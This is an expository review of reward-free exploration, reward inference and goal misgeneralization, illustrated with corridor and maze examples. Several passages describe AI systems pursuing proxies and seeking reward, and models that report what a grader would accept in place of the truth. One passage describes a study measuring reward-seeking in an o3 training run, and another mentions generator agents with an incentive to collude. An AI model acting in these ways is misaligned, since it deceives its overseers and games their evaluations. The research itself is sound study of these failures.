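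In a simulation of the four paths, with a new exploration policy every 50 episodes, the full version needed about 10,800 samples to reach a set level of regret. Random exploration needed about 17,800 and the simple version about 24,200. The simple version did worse than random exploration because it spent time on paths that didn't matter. In a small grid, all three needed between 45 and 48, so directed exploration helped only where some places were hard to reach.

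### One dataset for optimizing and inferring

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, ask whether data from reward-free exploration can also be used to infer rewards. They replace the feasible set with a graded measure called non-compatibility, which is the regret that the expert's policy would have under a given reward. Suppose an expert chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. The feasible set excludes any reward that ranks the cake or the soup above the muffin, however small the difference. Non-compatibility is only 0.01 for a reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and −1 for the soup, but it is 2 for a reward of −1 for the muffin and the cake and 1 for the soup.

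A reward can have low non-compatibility and still be wrong. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, −1 for the cake and 1 for the soup also scores 0.01, even if the expert loves cake and hates soup. The expert only chose the muffin, so its behaviour contains no information about the other two.

The agent can estimate the measure's two parts separately, using demonstrations for the value of the expert's policy and exploration for the best achievable value. The algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores with RF-Express and uses the demonstrations only afterwards. To judge any number of rewards to within ε, it needs on the order of H³SA(S + log(1/p))/ε² episodes of exploration, where p is the probability of failure. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do better by more than logarithmic factors. AceIRL's bound has only one factor of S because its confidence term is wide enough for one reward at a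 time, whereas RF-UCRL's covers every reward at once.

The same paper gives a lower bound of this form for reward-free exploration itself, so the H³ in the lower bound dates from 2024, two years before Ridel and Cohen's proof.

In the worst case, exploring for both purposes takes no more episodes than exploring for one. This led Lazzati and colleagues to define a more general problem, objective-free exploration, in which the agent must explore so that it can later solve any task in a given class, without knowing which one it will face. Reward-free exploration solves this problem for the class that contains optimizing any reward and judging the compatibility of any reward. They suggest that imitating an expert after observing only its states may also belong to this class, but it is an open question which other tasks do.

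The shared dataset comes from one environment, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity that a single environment leaves. If the expert always chooses the right door, the cheese reward and the shaped reward both have a non-compatibility of zero, and exploring the first building more thoroughly would only confirm this.

Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, show why a graded measure is necessary in large environments. Suppose there are S possible starting states, each episode lasts one step, and in every state the first action has reward θ and the second has reward 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible, but if the expert takes the second action in even one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. An observer who wants the exact feasible set must therefore check the expert's choice in every state, even though the reward depends on a single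 number. If all starting states are equally likely, one exception raises the non-compatibility of θ under the graded measure by only θ/S, so the observer can safely miss it.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that can't explore and have to use a fixed dataset. If the mouse never takes the right-hand door in any episode, the data can't show how much cheese it gives up by always going left, however many episodes there are. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define "robust" versions of compatibility for data that cover only part of the environment. The number of episodes needed then grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest state-action pair the dataset covers.

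### Asking for labels

Labels avoid the ambiguity of behaviour, because a single accurate label from the corner room is enough to distinguish the cheese reward from the shaped one. But someone has to provide each label, and an agent may visit millions of states. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) studies how many labels an agent needs if it explores first and then chooses which states and actions to ask a person about.

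The person answers only "good" or "bad", and may be wrong. Kong and Yang make three main assumptions about the labels:

- The true reward is always 0 or 1. It is 1 wherever the person would answer "good" more than half the time.
- The agent has a class of candidate functions for the probability of a "good" answer, and the correct function is in the class.
- The probability differs from one half by more than a margin Δ for every state and action. A person who is always right at least 80% of the time gives a margin of about 0.3.

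To choose each question, the agent considers pairs of candidate functions that nearly agree on all the questions it has already chosen. For each state and action in its data, it finds the most that two such functions could differ, then selects the state and action where this difference is largest. It doesn't need any answers to do this, so the person can receive all the questions in one batch. The agent then fits a function to the answers and rounds its predictions to 0 or 1.

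Up to logarithmic factors, the agent needs on the order of H·D²/Δ² labels, where D here is the dimension of the class. For linear functions of d features, D is about d. With 20 steps and 10 features, the formula gives about 22,000 labels for a margin of 0.3 and 800,000 for a margin of 0.05. Neither the number of states nor ε appears in the formula. Zhang and colleagues' lower bound for rewards seen as samples contains 1/ε² because in their example the best action is only slightly better than the others. Here every reward is 0 or 1, so once the agent's uncertainty is smaller than the margin, rounding makes its labels exactly right.

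The labels are right for every state and action in the data, but the learned reward also has to be accurate for policies the agent hasn't tried. Kong and Yang show that the data from the exploration phase cover the environment well enough for this to hold under any policy. In a tabular environment, the exploration takes on the order of H⁴SA/ε² + H³S²A/ε episodes. For environments with linear structure, they also have to assume that none of the features is negative.

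In their simulations, an agent that chose its questions this way needed about 70 labels to find a policy within 0.02 of the best, while an agent that didn't choose needed about 200. With a margin of 0.05, reaching an accuracy of 0.01 took about 150 labels and 2,000 steps in the environment.

The method needs fewer labels because it restricts the class of rewards. If any pattern of zeros and ones is possible, D grows to about SA, and asking about every state and action several times would take fewer labels. If the class is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. In the building where real and plastic cheese have the same features, an agent that has asked often enough about the real cheese has no reason to ask about the plastic cheese. Adding a feature that separates them would require relatively few extra labels, since going from 10 features to 11 raises the number of labels by about a fifth.

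## Does full coverage rule out a proxy that matches the goal?

An agent that explores thoroughly, and sees a correct label wherever it goes, can reject every proxy that would do serious harm in the environment it explored. This follows in a few lines from Jin and colleagues' coverage theorem, though they don't state it as a theorem. The agent may still pursue such a proxy, or do badly in situations the environment never produced.

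### From coverage to labels

Write r for the goal, q for the proxy, π* for a policy that is best for the goal and π̃ for one that is best for the proxy. Both rewards lie between 0 and 1 at every step. The regret of π̃ on the goal splits into three parts:

V(π*; r) − V(π̃; r) = [V(π*; r) − V(π*; q)] + [V(π*; q) − V(π̃; q)] + [V(π̃; q) − V(π̃; r)]

The middle part can't be positive, because no policy does better than π̃ under the proxy. Each of the other two compares the two rewards under a single policy, so by the formula for value it is at most the sum of μ·|r − q| over all steps, states and actions, where μ is that policy's occupancy.

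Let D be the average total difference between the two rewards' labels in one exploration episode. In significant states, no policy's occupancy is more than C = 2SAH times that of the data, so these states add at most CD to each part. In the remaining states, any policy spends at most HSδ steps per episode on average. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2SH²), which makes this ε/(2H). Counting both parts gives

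regret of π̃ on the goal ≤ 2CD + ε/H

If pursuing the proxy loses more than ε, the labels must therefore differ somewhere in the data. For episodes of at least two steps, D is then at least ε/(8SAH). The labels in one episode can differ by at most H in total, so on average at least one episode in every 8SAH²/ε contains a difference, and one difference is enough to reject the proxy.

The agent doesn't need to know in advance which proxy to look for. Each episode in the data includes a given significant state and action, at a given step, with probability at least δ/(2SAH), so about 4S²AH³/ε episodes, times a logarithmic factor, are enough to label all of them. Any reward that fits all these labels agrees with the goal in every significant state, so its best policy has regret of at most ε/H on the goal.

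Both counts start after the agent has learned its exploration policies. The agent needs more episodes than either count to collect enough data for planning, on the order of S²AH⁵/ε², so the labels come with data it needs anyway. The argument assumes that the agent sees every label and that the labels are noiseless. Under this approach, the agent also rejects some harmless proxies, such as shaped versions of the goal, because their labels differ from the goal's.

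### Ten cells and one piece of cheese

Suppose a mouse and a piece of cheese are in a corridor of ten cells, the first of which is the corner. Each can be in any cell, so there are 100 states, one for each pair of positions. The cheese doesn't move during an episode. The mouse can move left, move right or stay, and an episode has 20 steps. The goal gives 1 if the mouse is in the same cell as the cheese at the last step. The proxy gives 1 if the mouse is in the corner at the last step. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of episodes and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other nine cells. The designer sets ε to 0.05.

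Here C is 12,000, and a state is significant if some policy reaches it in at least one in every 1.6 million episodes. Each of the nine unusual cheese positions appears about once in 900 episodes, so the theorem covers them all. The formulas give 19 million episodes for exposing one harmful proxy and 19 billion, times a logarithm, for labeling everything.

These are worst-case figures, and this corridor is much easier. If the mouse wandered evenly over the cells and chose its actions at random, about one episode in 27,000 would include a given action in a given cell at a given step, with the cheese in a given unusual position.

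The corner proxy is even easier to tell from the goal. In one episode out of 100, a mouse that always heads for the corner finds no cheese there. The proxy predicts a reward of 1 in these episodes, but the label is 0. A million episodes contain about 10,000 such contradictions.

But the same mouse has a regret of only 0.01, a fifth of what the designer allows, so it counts as ε-optimal. The inequality guarantees a visible difference only for proxies that lead to regret above ε, so it doesn't exclude this mouse either.

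Whether training produces this mouse depends on how the planner uses the data. Jin and colleagues suggest two planners. Value iteration works backwards from the end of the episode and picks the best action in every state. Natural policy gradient starts with random actions and repeatedly raises the probability of the better ones in every state. With accurate data, either planner would also send the mouse to the cheese in the unusual levels, however rare they were.

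A neural network trained directly on its own episodes has less protection. It uses the same weights in every state, and each state affects those weights roughly in proportion to how often it occurs. If a small change to the weights improves behaviour in common levels and worsens it in rare ones, training will usually make that change.

The designer can ask for more accuracy instead. Suppose no level is more than k times as common in deployment as in training. Regret is never negative, so a policy with regret of at most ε in training has regret of at most kε in deployment. Here k plays the same role for levels as the coverage ratio does for states. If the cheese in deployment is never in the corner and is equally likely to be in each of the other cells, k is 100. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 5, which is useless because the mouse can't lose more than 1. To bring the bound down to 0.1, the designer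 has to set ε to 0.001, which takes 2,500 times as many episodes by the best formula for reward-free exploration.

### A cell behind a curtain

If a level never occurs in training, k is infinite and no value of ε is small enough. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in every training episode. The mouse can then reach only ten of the 100 states, where the goal and the proxy have the same labels. D is zero, and a mouse that heads for the corner has no regret. If its owner later puts the cheese in the fifth cell, the mouse walks past or away from it and earns nothing.

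Now suppose that the cheese always stays in the corner, but a curtain at the far end of the corridor hides an eleventh cell with a better piece. The hidden cheese gives a reward of 1, and the cheese in the corner gives 0.6. An ordinary learner may find the corner early, keep returning to it and never go behind the curtain. Its record then fits the proxy "go to the corner" perfectly, even though following this proxy earns 0.4 less reward per episode than going to the hidden cheese.

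Reward-free exploration solves this problem. Jin and colleagues' algorithm creates a reward for being in the eleventh cell and learns to get there. Some policy can reach that cell in every episode, so the coverage theorem guarantees that each action is taken there at the last step in at least one of every 1,320 episodes, on average. The first label from behind the curtain is then enough to reject the proxy.

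In both corridors the ordinary learner's record has a gap, but the record doesn't show what caused it. In one corridor, the agent avoided the cell behind the curtain, which it would have reached with better exploration. In the other, cheese never appeared in the fifth cell, and only someone able to change the environment could have put it there. The theorems on reward-free exploration address only the first kind of gap, because they treat the distribution of starting states as a fixed part of the environment.

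Thorough exploration could even make the second kind more dangerous. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralization requires training diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, and a proxy that correlates with the goal in training but diverges from it later. An agent that has explored every reachable state meets the first condition especially well, since it can find its way anywhere. If the environment never separates the goal from the proxy, the second condition still holds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeat a warning by Ngo, Chan and Mindermann that making capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could make outcomes worse.

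### Levels that tell two goals apart

Abdel Sadek and colleagues study the second kind of gap by sorting levels into types. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the goal, so training in it can never discourage an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A level is distinguishing, by a margin m, if some policy that is best for the proxy has a regret of more than m on the goal.

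The definition requires only that some policy be optimal for the proxy but not for the goal, because many policies may be optimal for the proxy. If walls cut the mouse off from the corner, no policy can earn the proxy's reward, so all policies are equally good for the proxy. One of them ignores the cheese, so the level is distinguishing. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese instead, all policies are equally good for the goal, so the level is non-distinguishing wherever the cheese is.

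The paper's first theorem concerns ordinary training, which tries to maximize the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Rewards are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. A share α of training levels is distinguishing by a margin m, this share rises to β in deployment, and all other levels are non-distinguishing. If α is at most ε, some policy is within ε of the best in training but, in deployment, is optimal for the proxy and falls short of the best on the goal by more than βm.

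The proof constructs the policy. In each distinguishing level, the policy acts optimally for the proxy but has regret above m on the goal. In every other level, it can act in any way that is optimal for the proxy, because that is also optimal for the goal. In training, its regret on the goal is at most 1 in a share α of levels and zero in the rest, so the average is at most ε. In deployment, its regret is above m in a share β of levels.

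The corridor mouse is an example of this, with α = 0.01. If the cheese is never in the corner in deployment, β is 1 and the mouse loses all the reward.

A larger share of distinguishing levels gives some protection, which grows gradually. A policy within ε of the best can lose more than m in at most a fraction ε/m of the training levels. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the cheese is away from the corner in 6% of episodes. To stay within ε of the best, the mouse has to find the cheese in at least one sixth of those episodes. If the cheese is away from the corner in 50% of episodes, the mouse has to find it in at least nine tenths of them.

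### Training for the worst level

The second theorem replaces the average with the worst case. Given a policy, an adversary picks the mix of levels that maximizes the policy's expected regret. The training objective, called minimax expected regret, is to make this maximum as low as possible.

If the policy can see which level it is in, it can act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore in any mix of levels at deployment. The corner mouse no longer qualifies, because it has a regret of 1 when the cheese is in the fifth cell. The adversary can always put the cheese there, no matter how rarely it was there in the original training mix.

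Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse. If a policy is within ε of the best in every possible mix of levels, it satisfies the minimax objective to within ε. A designer who wants protection against every change in the mix therefore wants exactly the policies that satisfy this objective, whatever training method produces them. If the adversary is imperfect but its choice always comes within η of the highest possible regret, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η.

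The adversary has to maximize regret rather than minimize reward. If the level space includes a corridor where the mouse can't reach the cheese, every policy earns zero there. An adversary that minimizes reward can always choose this corridor, so every policy looks equally bad and the corner mouse passes. Regret there is also zero for every policy, so an adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by choosing it.

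The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. Its best strategy against an adversary is to toss a coin, which gives a worst-case regret of 0.5. A policy that does this satisfies the objective equally well whether its regret in the other levels is zero or as high as 0.5. For example, the mouse could see the cheese in the fifth cell and still go to the corner half the time. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest adapting a refinement by Beukman and colleagues, which continues to reduce regret in the remaining levels once it can't be reduced further in the hardest ones.

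Minimax regret removes the problem of weight, but the adversary can choose only from levels the designer can generate. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which levels distinguish it from the goal. However, the available levels must include some that do, and the reward in them must be correct.

### Goals with exactly the same best policies

The first theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues relies on training accepting policies that are slightly worse than the best. Perfect optimization would eliminate the corner mouse if the cheese were ever outside the corner. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a result that holds even for perfect optimization.

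They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have exactly the same best policies under every distribution of situations used in training. The corridor is ambiguous between cheese and corner if the cheese is always in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of episodes, the corridor isn't ambiguous, because the best policy for reaching the cheese goes to it in those episodes too. One of Langosco and colleagues' mazes was also ambiguous. The agent always earned its reward by reaching a yellow line, so "reach something yellow" and "reach a line" had the same best policies.

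Suppose also that the second goal diverges from the first, meaning that in some new situation every policy that is best for the second goal does very badly on the first. Friedl and colleagues show that training may then produce an agent that misgeneralizes. Because the environment is ambiguous, an agent that behaves optimally for the second goal in every situation also behaves optimally for the first goal in training. A training process that accepts any agent with perfect training behaviour may therefore accept this one, even though it does very badly on the first goal in the new situation.

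The conclusion includes "may" because it assumes that the training process is indifferent, meaning that it could return any agent that behaves perfectly in training. Real training isn't indifferent, since it reliably favours some goals over others. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates one reason, which is that strategies the model already tries at the start of reinforcement learning can get reinforced first and crowd out others. A designer might use such a preference to favour the intended goal, but it would have to come from the starting point, the architecture or the algorithm, because the rewards can't supply it.

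Ambiguity is about which policies are best, so labels can still distinguish some of these goals, such as the cheese reward and the shaped reward in the building with two doors. Other pairs of goals also have identical labels.

### Whatever earns the reward

Friedl and colleagues apply their result to getting an AI system to report honestly what it knows about matters its developers can't check. In one of their examples, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and a model learns to predict the label. The engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples but would miss subtle flaws in harder code. A policy that reports whether the code is correct and a policy that reports what the engineer would say are therefore both perfect in training, but they give different answers on the harder code. Friedl and colleagues prove that an indifferent training process may return the second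 policy, which they call an evaluation simulator, even if every training label is right.

If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the model can predict, the result is worse. In that case, under some technical conditions, every model that performs perfectly in training is an evaluation simulator. The labels separate the two goals, but the wrong one fits them better. Random mistakes are less harmful, because a model that can't predict them may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

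The same thing could happen to the mouse. Suppose a supervisor gives out the reward while watching the corridor through a camera, and can't tell plastic cheese from real cheese. If the corridor never contains plastic cheese, all the labels are right, and "reach the cheese" has the same labels as "reach what the supervisor takes for cheese". If the corridor sometimes contains only plastic cheese, the supervisor rewards the mouse for reaching it. A mouse that can smell the difference and ignores the plastic then earns less than one that goes to either kind.

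No label can count against the proxy "whatever earns the reward", because its label in any state is by definition the value that the training process reports there. The goal has the same label wherever that value is right, and a wrong value contradicts only the goal. In the inequality for regret, D measures how far the proxy's labels differ from the goal's, so it is zero wherever the training process is right, and better coverage can't increase it.

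If the process reported the right value in every state the agent will ever encounter, the two rewards would be the same and confusing them would do no harm. They differ in states where the labels would be wrong and in states where nobody gives any. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that even with a perfect grader, a model could misgeneralize in situations where it isn't graded or where grading no longer influences it. They define reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what the model believes its grader rewards.

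Their method for detecting it doesn't rely on labels. They train two copies of a language model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. The first copy's documents imply that the grader rewards one style of code while the developer prefers another. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then write code, and the researchers measure how much more often the first copy uses the style its documents imply the grader rewards. If the first copy uses that style in 70% of cases and the second in 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points towards the grader's preference.

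Reversing both preferences matters because, if the documents described only the grader's taste, a model might adopt the style on the assumption that users liked it too. When the grader's and the developer's preferences conflict, the model has to side with one of them. In effect, the researchers use the model's beliefs to build a distinguishing level, then observe how the model behaves. In a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had no safety training, later versions tended to side with the grader more than earlier ones did.

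This method can show that a model seeks reward, but not how to train the tendency away. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalizing the behaviour may only change what the model believes the grader wants. There are also other proxies like "whatever earns the reward". Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motivations are at least about as plausible as a desire for reward in the current episode, and that they carry different risks.

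### Widening the environment

The most natural reply to all these results is that designers control the training environment. If the cheese is always in the corner, they can move it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues make this reply themselves and note that simulators and learned world models already allow training in a very wide range of situations.

The reply works for levels the designer can build. Suppose the agent picks the level itself, as an extra action at the start of each exploration episode. The agent can then influence where the cheese is, so cheese in the fifth cell is no different from a cell behind a curtain. Once the data are good enough, the estimated model is off by at most ε/2 for every policy, including those that begin by choosing a particular level. An exact planner can then find a policy with regret at most ε in each level. This is the minimax guarantee of Abdel Sadek and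 colleagues, and it follows directly from the three-part argument for reward-free exploration.

This requires a larger environment. When chance decides where the cheese is, the coverability of the corridor is at most 30, because a detail the agent can't influence doesn't add to it. When the agent decides, the limit rises to 300. Every further yes-or-no feature, such as whether a lamp is on, doubles the number of states. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the number of states, so each feature multiplies the episodes by four, and 20 features multiply them by about a trillion. An agent that knew the lamp didn't affect how it moves could avoid most of these extra episodes, but it would still need labels with the lamp on and off if the reward might depend on the lamp.

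An adversary may need much less coverage, because it only needs to find levels where the current policy does badly. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' mazes, an adversary that could edit levels prevented misgeneralization even when the original mix contained no distinguishing levels, provided its edits could create some. An adversary that can move walls but not cheese, for example, will never expose a mouse that prefers corners.

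The designer still has to decide what can vary. If the adversary can move the cheese, the designer doesn't need to suspect that the mouse likes corners, which is an advantage over testing for one suspected proxy at a time. But if the simulator contains no plastic cheese, no search through its levels will reveal that the mouse can't tell plastic from real. Coverage is now limited by what the designer thought to include rather than by the mix of levels.

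Wider environments are also harder to label correctly. If the designer adds plastic cheese to a corridor and the supervisor can't tell it from real cheese, the environment goes from being ambiguous to rewarding the wrong goal. Widening the environment therefore helps only to the extent that the designer can label the new situations correctly. No label counts against the goal "whatever earns the reward", so widening the environment can't rule that goal out.

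Full coverage might even make such a proxy more likely. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model published online, compares two ways for an AI model to earn reward: reasoning about what the grader will reward, or using skills specific to each environment. Both improve with practice, and practice in one environment may carry over to others. Suppose that reasoning about the grader earns more at first and carries over well, while the specific skills hardly carry over at all. If each environment passes on half of its effect to every other one, training on 100 environments strengthens the habit of reasoning about the grader about 50 times as fast as training on one. The specific skills get almost no such help. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently varied set of environments leads this reward-seeking habit to outcompete the specific skills even if it was very rare at the start, though a rarer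 habit needs more environments.

The post calls several of these assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models before anyone relies on the details. It also compares reward-seeking only with skills that work in one place, but the intended goal may carry over just as well as reward-seeking does. A reader of the post made a similar point about arithmetic, which is useful almost everywhere and isn't a form of reward-seeking. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese can do so in any maze, and in mazes with correct labels it gets as much reward as a mouse that tries to work out what its supervisor will reward. The toy model gives no reason to expect the second mouse rather than the first, unless the supervisor makes mistakes that the second mouse can exploit.

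## Experiments that vary how often goal and proxy disagree

The theorems show that a policy pursuing a proxy may still be near-optimal when the proxy fails in only a few training levels, but they don't show whether training will produce that policy. Researchers have studied this question in video games and mazes simple enough that they could build levels that distinguish the goal from the proxy and choose how many to include.

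### A coin at the end of the level

The first of these experiments used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

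They then trained more agents, placing the coin at random in a share of the training levels. A share of 2%, or about 2,000 levels in their usual training set of 100,000, made the failure much rarer, and larger shares reduced it further. They didn't try any share between 0 and 2%.

An agent that can't see the coin will still sometimes run into it, so the researchers also measured how often that would happen. Agents that had only seen the coin at the end of the level missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would, so the coin had some influence on them, though usually not enough to change where they went.

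In a maze, the same researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner and varied the region's size. When the region has more than a few cells, the cheese is rarely in the corner itself, so nearly every level contradicts the proxy "go to the corner". Yet the agents continued to rely on location until the region was quite large, because the levels were still consistent with the looser proxy "go to the upper right". The share of levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy depends on the proxy, and may be much smaller for a similar one.

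### Three mazes with rare exceptions

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied much smaller shares, in three mazes of 13 by 13 cells with walls placed at random.

- The first is the corner maze from earlier sections, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner.
- In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. The episode ends when the mouse reaches either one, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets no cheese.
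- In the third, called Keys and Chests, the mouse earns 1 for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is nearly always sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that collects all the keys first wastes time.

The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers tested each trained mouse on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator. They also checked that mice with low scores still did well in ordinary levels and earned a lot of the proxy reward, so general incompetence doesn't explain the low scores.

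Standard training, which draws levels at random from the fixed mix, misgeneralized in the corner maze and in Keys and Chests until goal and proxy disagreed in about 10% of levels. In the dish maze, about 1% was enough. The table compares these thresholds with CoinRun and with the best of the alternative methods in the same study, which looks for levels where the mouse has high regret.

| Environment | Proxy | Share at which standard training generalized well | Smallest share at which the best regret-based method did |
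|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Run to the end of the level | 2% or less | Not tested |
| Cheese in the corner | Go to the corner | About 10% | 0.001%, the smallest tested above zero |
| Cheese on a dish | Go to the dish | About 1% | 0.001%, the smallest tested above zero |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | 0.001%, the smallest tested above zero |

Even a small percentage amounts to many levels. In the first two mazes, training lasted 200 million steps across 256 parallel copies of the maze, and each copy got a new level every 128 steps, for a total of about 1.6 million levels. With a share of 1%, around 16,000 of them came from the distinguishing generator, and in the corner maze the mouse still learned to go to the corner. The training data covered the disagreement, but those levels carried too little weight to change the policy.

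### What sets the threshold

The theorem behind this study allows for a proxy-seeking policy when the share of distinguishing levels is at most ε, and the measured thresholds give a rough estimate of ε in practice. When 1% of levels are distinguishing, a corner mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, and training did not correct that loss. At 10%, the loss would be close to 0.1, and training removed it. Standard training in this maze therefore behaved as though its ε were between 0.01 and 0.1.

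Longer training should reduce ε, and it did in the dish maze. With a 0.1% share of exceptional levels, the mouse gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued beyond 200 million steps. The share stayed the same, so the improvement came from the additional training, which also included more exceptional levels. With smaller shares, even 1.5 billion steps of standard training reduced misgeneralization less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

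Elliott and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such delays. Their theory predicts that training moves in stages from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret, and regret fell sharply at each transition in their maze experiment. A short run may end before the last transition. Exceptions to the proxy were common in the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the earlier stages would last if exceptions were rare.

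The threshold also depends on how easily the network can detect the proxy. The mouse observes the dish maze as a stack of grids, each marking where one kind of thing is. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues used one grid for each, standard training became fairly robust even with small shares of distinguishing levels. Adding more copies of the dish grid made the mouse much more likely to misgeneralize. The rewards, levels and regrets were the same in every version, so ε and the share of distinguishing levels can't explain the difference. The network's input must therefore affect which near-optimal policy training finds.

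So neither 2% nor 10% is a safe share in general. The threshold could be different in the same maze if the dish were drawn differently.

### Letting an adversary choose the levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods as alternatives to a fixed mix. Both use a store of 4,096 levels to approximate the adversary in the minimax theorem.

The simpler method, robust prioritized level replay, keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. Some of the time it draws new levels from the original mix and estimates the mouse's regret on each without training on them. The rest of the time it trains the mouse on stored levels and updates their estimates. A level with cheese in the corner soon drops out because the mouse does well there, while a level with cheese elsewhere stays until the mouse learns to find it.

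The other method, ACCEL, also makes edited copies of the levels it trains on. In the main experiments, an edit could add or remove walls or move the mouse's starting position, but not move the cheese. A copy of a distinguishing level was therefore usually distinguishing too, so ACCEL could turn one rare find into many similar levels.

In the corner maze, every version of these methods generalized well when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the original mix, a share at which standard training failed. Some versions generalized well with much smaller shares. The adversaries chose distinguishing levels far more often than those levels appeared in the original mix, except in one case in Keys and Chests. ACCEL, when given the exact regret, worked in all three environments with every share above zero. With a share of 0.001% in the corner maze, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels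 from the original mix, whereas standard training failed there with about 16,000.

The methods have to play extra episodes to estimate regret, so training took about 80 minutes instead of 40 in the first two mazes, with the same number of steps used to update the mouse. Standard training could run twice as long in about the same computing time, but the results from longer training suggest that this would help much less.

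The minimax theorem predicts no threshold, but the real adversaries had thresholds. They chose a smaller share of distinguishing levels as the original mix contained fewer, and they had none to choose when the mix contained none and their edits couldn't create any.

The researchers studied the second limit by giving ACCEL different kinds of edits. In one version, each edited level got a new cheese position, with the cheese in the corner as often as in the original mix. This version did worse than the main one because the edits turned nearly every copy of a rare level into an ordinary one. In another version, the final edit put the cheese anywhere in the maze. That adversary filled its store with distinguishing levels even when the original mix contained none, and the mouse generalized well.

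A good average score can also hide failures in particular mazes. The researchers tested some of the trained mice, each in 122 copies of one corner maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Better methods and larger shares made the mice succeed with more cheese positions, but some mice still failed with others.

An adversary that looked for levels with low reward instead of high regret did far worse, as the theory predicts. In the corner maze, about 80% of the levels it stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The mouse rarely earned a reward and didn't learn to do well even in ordinary levels.

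### When nobody knows the best possible score

To calculate regret exactly, an adversary needs the best possible score in each level, which is usually unknown. The study therefore tried two ways of estimating regret. One used a program that solves each maze exactly. The other subtracted the mouse's current average score in a level from its highest score there so far.

The second estimate worked well enough in the corner and dish mazes, but it failed in Keys and Chests. Suppose a level has 10 keys and 3 chests, and a perfect mouse would score 2.9. A mouse that gathers keys first scores 1.5 on average and has never scored above 1.6. Its true regret is 1.4, but the estimate is only 0.1. In an ordinary level, the same mouse might average 2.4 but have once scored 2.8 by luck, so the estimate is 0.4. The adversary then prefers the ordinary level, although the mouse has less to learn there.

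Lucky high scores are especially unlikely in this maze's distinguishing levels because those levels have few chests to stumble on. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than standard training, and its adversary no longer favoured distinguishing levels. ACCEL's ability to copy levels seems to have made the problem worse, since it could multiply the wrong ones. The minimax guarantee weakens by the amount of regret the adversary misses, which could be most of the regret here.

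PAIRED, an older method, instead estimates regret by training two agents and subtracting one's score from the other's. A third program designs levels to make this difference large. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how this rewards the designer for helping the stronger agent, which gives the two an incentive to collude. A large difference may then reflect their cooperation more than any weakness in the other agent.

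Better estimates of regret may be possible. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that existing estimates fail to identify challenging levels, and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Their replacement found harder levels and, combined with a new way of generating them, consistently trained better agents than earlier methods. They studied how well agents cope with new levels, so we don't yet know whether the improvement also prevents misgeneralization in mazes like Keys and Chests.

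### Choices that training never tested

Training cannot favour the goal over the proxy, or the reverse, when the two never disagree. Brown and Young studied this case with 298 agents that had trained in 8-by-8 mazes to reach one coloured shape, such as a red cross, or two in succession. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, presented each pair 100 times, and recorded which object the agent reached first. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained to reach.

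An agent that has only ever seen a red cross could be pursuing red things, crosses, red crosses or any object at all. These goals all earn the same reward in training, so the agent's choices between objects could have been haphazard. To test whether they were, the researchers gave each object a score for each agent, on the scale used to rate chess players. A lead of 400 points means the agent should choose the higher-scoring object about ten times as often. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict its preferences in the rest. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the preferred object correctly in 90% of the held-out pairs.

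The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that the reward hadn't determined. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

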